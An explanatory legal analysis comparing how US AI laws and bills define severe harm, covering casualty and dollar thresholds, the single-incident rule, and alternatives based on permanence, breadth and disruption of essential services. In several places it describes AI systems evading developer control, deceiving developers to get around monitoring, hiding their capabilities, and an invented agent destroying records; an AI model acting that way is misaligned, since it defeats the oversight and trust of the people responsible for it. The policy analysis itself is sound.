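# Permanence, people affected and essential services as measures of AI harm in law

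## How AI laws measure severity now, and three alternatives

A severity criterion is the part of a legal definition that sets how bad a harm must be before the law responds. Such criteria are common in ordinary law, and many theft statutes, for example, treat taking property above a set value as a more serious crime. American laws on frontier AI models (the largest general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) define a harm as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. This casualty-and-dollar threshold determines which dangers a developer must assess, publish plans for and report to a government office.

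A legislature could instead measure severity by whether anyone can undo the harm, by how many people the harm reaches even if it injures none of them, or by whether an essential service or public institution has stopped working. Laws and bills in several jurisdictions already use such measures, as do some AI companies' own policies. Whether these measures improve on a count depends on which harms the count misses and how much trouble looser wording causes the people who must apply it.

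### The threshold in California and New York

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The text is available in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of the statute's duties depend on its definition of "catastrophic risk", so changing that definition would expand or narrow them. A large frontier developer (a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations) must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must summarise its assessments when it releases a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months. The statute also protects staff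 who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger.

A danger has to satisfy every part of the definition:

- The risk is foreseeable and material, and the developer's work on the model would "materially contribute" to the harm.
- The harm is large enough: more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or the value of damaged and lost property exceeds $1 billion.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
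- In that incident the model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or it acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already public in a similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from combinations of software in which the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

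Deaths and serious injuries count equally, so 51 serious injuries pass the threshold but 50 deaths do not. Property includes intangible property, which could cover data or patents, but a separate section excludes losses in the value of equity. If a model's error cut a company's market value by $30 billion, that loss would not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated rewrite of it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. As rewritten, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition almost word for word, including the exclusion of lost equity value. The main differences are that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical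 incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets a maximum penalty of $3 million for a repeat violation, compared with $1 million in California.

*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine state, international and industry frameworks by the think tank CSIS, found high casualty or dollar thresholds in all current US frontier AI bills.

### The FRONTIER Act and the single-incident rule

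The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would write the same numbers into federal law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and its five original cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would also bar states from imposing their own new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of that clause, so the federal definition could displace the state ones. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress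 ends in January 2027.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the structure of California's law but changes some details. It adds help with a cyber weapon to the list of model conduct, which already includes help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The help need only be unavailable to the public, whereas California requires it to be "expert-level". As in California, property includes intangible property and excludes lost equity value.

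Like the state laws, the bill counts only harm "arising from a single incident", which excludes harm that accumulates over many incidents. Suppose a model, acting without human oversight, tricks people out of $5 million a week. That is theft by false pretense, which is on the list of conduct, and in four years the total passes $1 billion. But each theft is a separate incident, and none comes near the threshold. A government lawyer could argue that the whole campaign is one incident, since neither the state laws nor the bill defines "incident".

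The drafting history would help the developer answer that argument. An early version of SB 53, described in MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The enacted law kept only the single incident. At the federal level, Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft of June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had no single-incident wording. It required only that the deaths or damage come about "as a result of" the listed conduct. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) identified this as one of the draft's few departures from the state definitions. Seven weeks later, the July text restored the single-incident rule. The slow fraud would have counted under the June wording but probably would not count under July's.

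In SB 53, the phrase about a single incident directly follows the dollar figure, so it could be read strictly as applying only to property damage. That reading would leave the death count with no link to anything the model did, because the list of model conduct is attached to the same phrase. The FRONTIER Act has an extra comma before "arising", which makes it natural to read the phrase as applying to both deaths and property damage.

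The federal FRONTIER Act mostly does not use numerical thresholds for incident reports, though it does for catastrophic risk. A developer must report unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers a model acquires in training, which a thief would need to run a copy) or a loss of control of the model, even if nobody is harmed. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the episode demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer has 72 hours to report once it knows enough to reasonably believe that the event occurred. If the event poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must alert law enforcement within 24 hours.

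California and New York set a higher threshold for reporting. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, though one injury is enough. In California, that limit came out of negotiation. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists it among the changes that answered opponents' concerns.

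All four texts use the same two numbers, 50 people and $1 billion, but differ on other points. The June draft's deadline and penalty are as reported by the Future of Privacy Forum.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-incident rule | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lost equity value | Excluded | Excluded | No exclusion | Excluded |
| Report of stolen weights or loss of control | Only after death or bodily injury | Only after death or bodily injury | No harm needed | No harm needed |
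| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for failing to report | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

### Why the drafters chose numbers

The findings in SB 53 call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" and warn against burdening smaller companies, but they don't justify the law's figures. The law comes closest to explaining what makes a good threshold where it requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of the models and companies it covers. The department must aim for simple tests that a company can apply before it starts training a model and that outsiders can verify. Those instructions concern computing power and company size, but the same reasoning applies to harm. Two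 officials who disagree about whether an event was "grave" can still agree on how many people died in it. Obernolte made a similar appeal for the federal bill, which he said would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance.

Bargaining explains at least as much. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that defined harm more broadly, legislators narrowed its successor, SB 53, to meet opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They refined definitions, excluded lost equity value and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, though they also broadened the bill by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50. CSIS describes the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and those that mirrored industry practice became law. Anthropic (2026), which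 develops Claude and supported SB 53, has since recommended a definition in line with California's in its own proposal for federal legislation.

The numerical threshold provides less certainty than it seems to, however. It is useful for establishing how large an event a developer should consider, but the developer still has the harder task of forecasting, before any harm has occurred, whether its model could foreseeably and materially contribute to an event of that size. Both "foreseeably" and "materially" call for judgment, and SB 53 does not define "serious injury."

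### Permanence, breadth and function

Some of those who chose a count also considered other kinds of severity. Anthropic's proposal covers dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control partly because the harm would be "difficult to reverse", but the threshold it recommends does not measure reversibility. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned legislators about labor displacement, privacy risks, and failures that could spread through healthcare or finance when many institutions rely on the same few models. Most of these could do great damage without killing 51 people in one event.

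A permanence criterion measures severity by whether anyone can reverse or remedy the harm, and how long that would take. Deleting a database, for example, is more severe if there is no good backup, because the data may be lost permanently.

A breadth criterion counts the people a harm affects, whether or not it injures any of them. Like the casualty threshold, it is a count, so it keeps some of that threshold's appeal, but it needs a rule for deciding who is affected. Someone whose bank account freezes for a minute and someone who loses their savings are both affected in some sense.

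Under a function criterion, severity depends on whether an essential service, market or public institution has stopped working or been damaged. Many versions refer to critical infrastructure, meaning systems and assets whose loss would badly weaken security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition differs by jurisdiction, so a payroll processor or a land registry may be covered in some jurisdictions but not others.

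Permanence, the number of people affected and disruption to essential services vary independently. A harm can affect millions of people for a few days, or permanently ruin a few hundred lives. Whether a law joins these criteria with "or" or "and" therefore matters as much as which criteria it includes. Each criterion added with "or" brings in more events, while each one added with "and" excludes some. For example, a law limited to disruption that is both serious and irreversible does not apply to a long blackout after which power is restored.

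### What a criterion can trigger

How much a vague criterion matters depends on its legal consequence, meaning what follows when an event or risk meets it. The lightest consequence is a study, in which an agency examines a class of harms and reports to the legislature. If the definition is loose, the worst likely outcome is a poorly focused report. A risk assessment is more demanding, because companies must decide which dangers fall inside the definition and write down their reasoning. An incident report also has a deadline, and a developer with 72 hours to act, perhaps during an ongoing emergency, needs a criterion it can apply with incomplete facts.

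The next duty is to mitigate, which means a company must reduce the risk. SB 53 imposes a mild form of this duty by requiring a large developer to comply with the framework it wrote for itself. The FRONTIER Act would go further for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

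According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model on a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", for up to 45 days provisionally and 90 days under a final order. Renewal would require a fresh finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violation would be a crime. The power to suspend depends on the full casualty-and-dollar threshold, whereas a stolen set of weights triggers only a report. The bill therefore sets a stricter trigger for the heavier consequence.

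For many companies, the heaviest consequence would be liability to the people they harm, which neither state law creates. The RAISE Act expressly creates no private right to sue, and under California's SB 53 only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties. Those penalties apply when a developer fails to publish required documents, makes false statements, reports late or violates its own framework. A developer whose model caused 51 deaths would owe no penalty under SB 53 if it had published honest documents, followed its framework and reported on time, though it could still face claims under other law.

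### Three invented incidents

The three invented cases below show how the count and the alternatives differ. In each case, nobody is injured and total losses stay under $1 billion. The AI system is always a frontier model, so the only question is whether the harm qualifies under SB 53.

In Incident A, a fault in an AI system delays wage and benefit payments to 4 million people for three days. Some of them miss the rent or pay overdraft fees, but no one dies or is seriously injured, so no one counts toward the 50. Because every payment eventually arrives in full, the remaining losses are late fees and the cost of emergency borrowing. These would have to average more than $250 a person to pass $1 billion, and a court might doubt that they are damage to "property". The incident may also not count because an ordinary fault involves no weapon, crime or escape from control.

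In Incident B, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) destroys 300,000 civil-registry records of births, marriages and deaths, together with their backups. This comes closer to qualifying, because it is one event, the records are plausibly property, and an agent that slipped its operator's control would satisfy the conduct requirement. But the damage is too small, since each record would have to be worth more than about $3,300 to reach the threshold. Clerks can rebuild some of the entries from hospital or church papers, and the cost of doing so counts towards the total. Where no such papers survive, the entry is lost forever, but its permanence adds nothing to the total. SB 53 would not even require a report, since nobody was hurt. The FRONTIER Act would require one if the agent's behaviour amounted to a loss of control, whether the records were lost forever or all restored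 that afternoon.

In Incident C, a widely used hiring model wrongly screens out 2 million people over two years. There are no casualties, and a wrongful rejection is not on the list of model conduct. The single-incident rule also excludes it, because the harm consists of 2 million separate decisions by many employers. Losses averaging just over $500 a person would total more than $1 billion, but wages an applicant never earned are hard to describe as damaged property, and in most cases the employer paid them to someone else. Restoring California's earlier phrase about a "scheme, or course of conduct" might solve the timing problem, but the other obstacles would remain. Many of the applicants would also never learn that a model had turned them down.

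## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act: civil liberties and economic competition

California's definition excludes the hiring model in Incident C on several grounds, but a bill before the US Senate might cover it. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill, S. 2938, on 29 September 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. It would create a program in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems for "adverse AI incidents", which include "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

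The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure as in SB 53. It has no revenue test, so a small company that trained such a system would have the same duties as the largest developers.

### The six limbs of the definition

The bill defines an adverse AI incident as an incident "relating to" an AI system that involves at least one of six things, lettered A to F.

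| Limb | What it covers | Must harm occur? | Definition of its key terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of control | Usually not | Seven kinds of behavior |
| B | Risk of weaponization by an adversary of the United States | No, a risk is enough | Existing federal lists of foreign adversaries and terrorist organizations |
| C | Threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure | No, a threat is enough | A 2001 statute |
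| D | Significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets | Yes | None |
| E | Scheming, meaning that a system deceives its designers or operators | No | Two examples, such as hiding its true capabilities |
| F | An attempt at anything in A to E | No | Depends on the limb |

Limb C measures harm by its effect on how a service functions, and its threshold is low because the service need not stop. Limb D applies the same idea to markets and freedoms. No limb depends on whether the harm can be reversed or how many people it affects.

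Only limb D contains a word of degree, "significant". The others depend on the kind of event, and some are very broad. A loss-of-control scenario occurs when a system "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". Read literally, that includes a chatbot that answers in French after its operator told it to use English. The registry deletion in Incident B would clearly qualify if the agent ignored its instructions, whether or not there was a backup. The payment fault in Incident A would also qualify, either because the system behaved contrary to its programming or because it threatened the reliability of payment infrastructure.

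Incident C is harder to fit within the definition. If the hiring model ranked applicants as its operators had instructed, it neither escaped control nor deceived anyone. Only limb D could then cover the incident, and limb D has the least guidance on what its words mean.

### What "significant erosion" leaves open

The bill sets no number, baseline or period for "significant erosion". Suppose the employment of translators falls by 30% in the four years after a capable model comes out. A tester could compare the new level with the year before release or with an earlier peak, and could treat translation as its own market or as a small part of office work. Depending on these choices, the erosion could look severe or negligible. "Healthy" also requires judgment, because a labor market can have rising wages but few openings for beginners.

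"Incident" also fits badly with "erosion", because an incident normally happens on a particular date and erosion is gradual. Limb D has no single-incident rule like California's, so nothing expressly stops the Energy Department from treating two years of hiring decisions as one adverse incident, though a developer could argue that a two-year trend is not an incident.

The bill uses "economic competition" inconsistently. The opening statement of Congress's views refers to "economic competitiveness", which usually means how well a country's firms do against foreign ones, while the definition refers to competition, which usually means rivalry between firms in a market. A model that let one American company dominate its industry worldwide could improve American competitiveness but damage competition. A later provision refers to competition "including in labor markets", although limb D lists labor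 markets separately.

"Civil liberties" normally means freedoms that people hold against the state, such as speech, privacy and due process. A model that let police identify everyone at a protest from video would be a natural example of a threat to them. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, but S. 2938 has no such exclusion, so the Energy Department might have to assess what other federal agencies could lawfully do with a model. Lawyers would more often describe a private employer's unfair rejection of job applicants as a civil rights issue than a civil liberties one, because civil rights protect people from unequal treatment.

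Limb D joins its three items with "and". Read strictly, it requires an erosion of all three together, so Incident C would fall outside it unless the hiring model had also damaged civil liberties and competition. The drafting gives this reading some support. The list of limbs ends in "or", and limb B uses "or" between its own items, so the "and" in limb D looks deliberate. But ordinary English often uses "and" for a list of separate cases. For example, a rule against the theft of bicycles, scooters and skateboards applies to someone who steals only a bicycle.

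Limb D is better read as covering damage to any one of the three. An event that damaged all three at once would be so rare that the limb would almost never apply, and elsewhere the bill treats threats to competition and to civil liberties as separate matters for the Energy Department to consider. The ambiguity still matters, because in *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024) the Supreme Court divided 6–3 over the meaning of "and" in a list of conditions in a sentencing law. Replacing "and" with "or" in limb D would remove the doubt.

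### Evidence that one model eroded competition

Suppose most petrol stations in a region let the same model set their prices, and prices rise by 8%. An investigator would first define the market, then find out what prices were before the stations adopted the model. Rising oil costs could explain the increase, so the investigator would look at similar regions where stations did not use the model. If prices rose by only 2% there, the model might account for the other six percentage points. But the station owners could have told the model not to undercut neighboring stations, in which case they would be at least as much the cause as the model.

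This kind of study can be done only after the model has been in use for some time. The Energy Department's program would instead estimate "the likelihood of adverse AI incidents for a given advanced AI system". Its testers could run several copies of a model as rival sellers in a simulated market and see whether prices settle above the competitive level. They could also test how well a model identifies people in crowd footage, or what share of a bookkeeper's tasks it completes. These tests measure what a model can do, but whether it erodes competition, civil liberties or labor markets depends on who buys it, what they do with it and what the law allows.

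The bill is also hard to apply to markets because its test covers a single system, while damage to markets often comes from many systems together. If five models can do a bookkeeper's work equally well and employers use all five, withdrawing any one would save almost no jobs, and its developer could truthfully say that the outcome would have been the same without it. By that reasoning, none of the five eroded the labor market, even though bookkeepers lost their jobs to them. Biological weapons raise this problem less often, because an investigator may be able to trace an attack to the model that helped the attacker.

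Market dominance raises a different problem, because a model can take customers from its rivals simply by being better, which is how competition is supposed to work. Antitrust lawyers therefore distinguish harm to competitors from harm to competition, and they usually look for conduct such as exclusive contracts or a merger. A laboratory test of the model would not reveal this evidence, because it concerns the company.

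The Energy Department is an odd choice to evaluate risks to civil liberties and economic competition. It runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, which suits it to classified work on weaponization. The bill gives no role to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, or to the Department of Labor. It also provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out. A program with limited funds would probably concentrate on the dangers its staff already know how to test.

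### What the definition triggers

The operative part of the bill uses the term "adverse AI incident" only once, where it directs the testing. After the tests, the program would give each developer a formal report on the risks found and recommend ways to reduce them. The program would have to begin within 90 days of enactment.

Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, with annual updates. The plan must assess whether the tested systems could "threaten economic competition (including in labor markets)" or "undermine civil liberties", along with their potential to escape oversight or threaten humanity's existence. This provision suits slow harms better than the testing provision does. It refers to tested systems in the plural, so the plan could consider their combined effect, and the annual updates could track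 changes over time. But the first plan would be due about nine months after the program's deadline for starting, too early to observe much erosion of a labor market. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The Act requires every covered developer to take part in the program and, on request, hand over what the program needs, which may include the system's code, training data and weights. No one may deploy an advanced system without meeting those obligations. Anyone who violates either rule faces a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation, with no stated maximum. The fine does not depend on whether an adverse incident occurred or how severe it was.

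Limb D leads only to testing and reports, so a developer could cooperate fully, receive a report predicting serious damage to civil liberties, and release the model the next day without owing anything under the bill. The limb's loose wording therefore does relatively little harm, and the yearly updates would let the Energy Department correct a poor first reading of "significant". AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) classes the bill as applying primarily to government, which is accurate for limb D but less so for a company facing fines of at least $365 million a year.

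The definition's vagueness could still affect developers through requests for information. Developers must supply materials "necessary to carry out the program", and studying labor markets requires different materials from studying bioweapons. For example, the Secretary could ask for a list of a developer's corporate customers to estimate which jobs were at risk. A developer that thought this request went too far would risk a fine that grows every day if it refused while the dispute continued. A short rule on how to contest a request would address this without changing the definition.

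If Congress made limb D the test for a ban, these questions would matter much more. A developer would need to know before release how much erosion was too much, over what period and compared with what. The Energy Department would have to defend its answer in court, where a developer could also argue that the words were too vague to give fair notice. Liability would also raise the problem of causation. A bankrupt rival could sue, claiming that the model had eroded competition, and a jury would have to decide whether the rival lost to unfair conduct or to a better product. Lawyers would also have strong reason to dispute the meaning of "and" in the limb.

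The bill leaves room for Congress to take that step later. The Energy Department's plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on its test data. In principle, testers would learn which effects they can measure, and Congress could then write a narrower rule. The danger is that a later Congress copies limb D into a licensing law without using the test results to narrow it.

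### The older definition of a significant cyber incident

Federal officials have used a similar list of harms for a decade. Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in July 2016, sets out how agencies respond to cyberattacks. It defines a significant cyber incident as an incident, or a group of related incidents taken together, that is likely to cause "demonstrable harm" to U.S. national security interests, foreign relations or the economy, or to the "public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety of the American people".

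The directive's wording avoids two of limb D's problems. It uses "or", so harm to civil liberties alone is enough, and it counts related incidents together, which allows for harm that accumulates. But it is no more precise than limb D about how much harm is required. Agencies rate cyber incidents from 0 to 5 and treat level 3 and above as significant. The scale describes the impact as "demonstrable" at level 3 and "significant" at level 4, but gives no figures for either.

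Officials have managed to apply the definition of a significant cyber incident because its exact boundary has few consequences. When an incident qualifies, agencies form a coordination group, in which the FBI leads the investigation and the Department of Homeland Security leads the help to victims. They formed one in December 2020, after Russian intelligence hackers tampered with software updates from the company SolarWinds and entered the networks of several federal agencies. The threat to national security was obvious, so officials could act without deciding whether the intrusion had also harmed civil liberties or public confidence. The case is good evidence that a broad list of harms can work for coordinating a response, but it does little to show that anyone can measure harm to civil liberties on its own.

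Congress put nearly the same definition into the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, adding that the Secretary of Homeland Security determines whether an incident meets it. The law's 72-hour reporting duty, however, applies to a "covered cyber incident", a separate term that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must define by rule. When a covered incident also meets the definition of a significant one, the agency must review it and publicise ways to prevent similar incidents. Congress thus used the broad definition to direct the agency's work but not to set the companies' duty, much as S. 2938 separates the testing from the fine.

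### The sponsors' reasons and other readings

Hawley presented civil liberties as one of the bill's main purposes. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports him saying that Congress must not let "national security, civil liberties, and labor protections" come second to AI. His office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) names the same three concerns. A sponsor's statement in Captain Compliance's *Congress's AI Evaluation Act* describes a federal body that would examine models for threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties. None of these descriptions mentions economic competition. "Labor protections" also differs in meaning from "healthy labor markets", since workers could be unable to find jobs even if all their legal protections remained in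 place.

Supporters valued different parts of the bill. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said in ARI's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that the country needs federal oversight that protects national security, families and the workforce. MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the danger of human extinction from superintelligent AI, praised the bill's focus on loss of control, weaponization, critical infrastructure and scheming in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). It called these the failures most likely to produce "civilizational catastrophe" and left limb D off the list. It suggested international coordination and earlier disclosure, before training begins or a company uses a model internally.

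Some early commentary focused on how much power the bill would give the government. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) described it as requiring testing and approval before deployment. The bill requires participation and disclosure, but it has no step at which the Energy Department approves a model. It also does not define "participate", so Reason's reading would be more plausible if the department took the word to mean waiting until its tests are finished. Chemical Facility Security News accepted that the department would gain no direct regulatory authority, but argued that compulsory disclosure backed by a fine amounts to "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into an active one. If that prediction is right, the vagueness of limb D would have greater consequences later than it does now.

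### The bill's status and later federal proposals

The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day the sponsors introduced it. A year later, the sponsors were still asking for a vote. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal had written to congressional leaders after AI agents hacked into public websites and systems. They cited the havoc such agents could cause to "our cyber infrastructure" and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." The case for the bill had moved toward limbs A and C. Like the FRONTIER Act, S. 2938 will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress enacts it.

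Parts of S. 2938 have reappeared in a March 2026 discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, which includes an Energy Department evaluation program. Her office's summary keeps the term "adverse AI incidents" and gives loss of control and weaponization as its examples. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) attacked the draft as a threat to American technological leadership, partly because the draft would have the department study nationalization. S. 2938 contains a similar instruction, but only for the case where superintelligence seems likely to arise.

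The main Senate negotiations of autumn 2026 began from a narrower idea of harm. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, was working with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quoted Cruz describing the subject as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". The consequences under discussion were much heavier than those in S. 2938. Negotiators were considering requiring companies to show that they take reasonable precautions against harm (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). They also wanted the federal government to be able to block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The negotiators had not published their draft,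 so Cruz's phrase is only a rough guide to its scope, but it suggests a focus far from labor markets.

Outside groups did not press senators to widen the bill. In a letter of 16 September, published by ARI (2026), a coalition asked the Senate for binding standards set by government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. The signatories included Common Cause and Public Citizen, which campaign on democracy and corporate power, yet the letter mentions neither civil liberties nor competition. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that any committee vote on changes to the bill would have to wait for the "lame duck" session after the November election.

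Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks and published her own framework on 7 October. It separates loss of control from the other harms that limb D groups with it. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), federal standards would address catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, loss of human control and agents that escape secure testing. A different principle covers support for workers, human oversight of "consequential AI" and the protection of children.

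That arrangement has an advantage over limb D, because a law could require an audit before release for bioweapons risk and use other tools, such as training funds or a right to human review, for job losses and unfair decisions. Its drawback is that harm to civil liberties would not count as catastrophic, however large it became. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that the framework had no legislative text, that it might become several bills, and that its penalties were undecided. It also reported that Cantwell could return to the committee's chair if Democrats won the Senate, which they have since done.

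By early December the House and Senate had stronger proposals before them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act that no longer overrides stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, while the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for some unintended actions their models take against third parties. If consequences like these depended on a phrase such as "significant erosion", the law would need to specify how much erosion counts, against what baseline and over what period.

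## The ARCH Act and SB 1047: infrastructure disruption and harms of comparable severity

Vague wording has limited consequences in S. 2938 because it leads only to tests and reports. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, makes liability depend on a vague phrase. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published it in July 2026 as a model bill, a template for state legislators to introduce as their own. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning they would have to pay even if they had taken every reasonable precaution.

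Harm is catastrophic if an AI model causes any one of four results:

| Result | Threshold | Does harm add up over twelve months? |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 or more people | Yes, across all of one developer's models |
| Substantial physical injury or illness | 500 or more people | Yes, across all of one developer's models |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | "Significant" | The bill does not say |
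| Property damage | More than $1 billion | Yes |

The twelve-month periods remove most of the effect of California's single-incident rule. If a developer's models caused two deaths a week in unrelated accidents, the total would reach 104 in a year and the developer would be liable for all of them. The slow fraud that takes $5 million a week would still not be covered, because it takes only $260 million in a year. To be covered, it would have to take more than $19 million a week, and a court would have to accept that stolen money is damaged property.

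Unlike California's law, the ARCH Act has no list of qualifying model conduct, so an ordinary software fault counts as much as a cyberattack. But its casualty thresholds are harder to meet than California's in one respect, because it counts deaths and injuries separately. An accident that killed 99 people and injured 499 would meet neither threshold.

The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes all four kinds of harm as "Measured per event or over any 12-month period," but the bill itself does not apply this measure to infrastructure. If a model caused twenty one-hour failures of a state's emergency phone line in a year, the failures would count together under the summary's description. Under the bill's wording, the developer could argue that they should not, because the drafters added up harm in the other three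 cases and chose not to for infrastructure.

### The federal definition of critical infrastructure

The ARCH Act takes its main definition from the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section (42 U.S.C. 5195c), which defines critical infrastructure as "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the ..." that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or national public health or safety. S. 2938 uses the same definition. Congress enacted the definition in October 2001 in a statute that set a national policy on infrastructure and created a center to simulate failures, but did not make anyone's liability depend on the definition.

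The definition of critical infrastructure depends on what would happen if the country lost a system, not on how bad a particular failure is. The electricity grid qualifies because losing it would be disastrous, and it still qualifies when one substation goes down for an hour. The ARCH Act therefore relies entirely on the word "significant" to separate catastrophic disruptions from minor ones.

The same federal section gives some guidance on the meaning of "significant". It declares a policy that any disruption should be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable" and minimally harmful to the economy, government services and national security. A court could infer that a disruption is significant if it is long, widespread or hard to manage. But Congress wrote those words as a goal for government and included no figures, so a court would still have to decide how long, widespread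 or hard to manage a disruption must be.

It is also unclear which systems are vital enough to meet the statute's definition. The statute's findings mention telecommunications, energy, financial services, water and transportation. A 2013 presidential directive listed 16 sectors, including "commercial facilities", which covers hotels and shopping centers. Few individual hotels are vital to the United States, so being in a listed sector is not enough to show that a system meets the definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* lists defining and identifying such infrastructure among the areas of enduring concern.

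The ARCH Act adds to the federal text "any model or asset whose disruption would have a debilitating impact" on the state's own security, economic stability, public health or safety. This makes sense for a state law. The closure of Honolulu's harbor might have little effect on the national economy, but it could seriously harm Hawaii, which imports most of its food.

The word "model" in that passage is probably a drafting slip. Federal law refers to "systems and assets", and the ARCH Act seems to have replaced "system" with "model" throughout. Its definition of AI, for example, begins with an "engineered or machine-based model", where SB 1047 had "system". Read literally, the passage means that an AI model can itself be the infrastructure. If a state's hospitals came to rely on one model and a faulty update took it offline for a week, its developer might be strictly liable for the failure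 of its own product. That rule may be sensible, but the drafters probably didn't intend it.

The uncertainty also affects which developers the bill covers. A frontier model must meet a computing threshold, which the template sets at 10²⁶ operations, and be capable of causing harm of the "character and magnitude" that the definition describes. So a developer would need some idea of what a significant disruption is to know whether the bill applied to its model.

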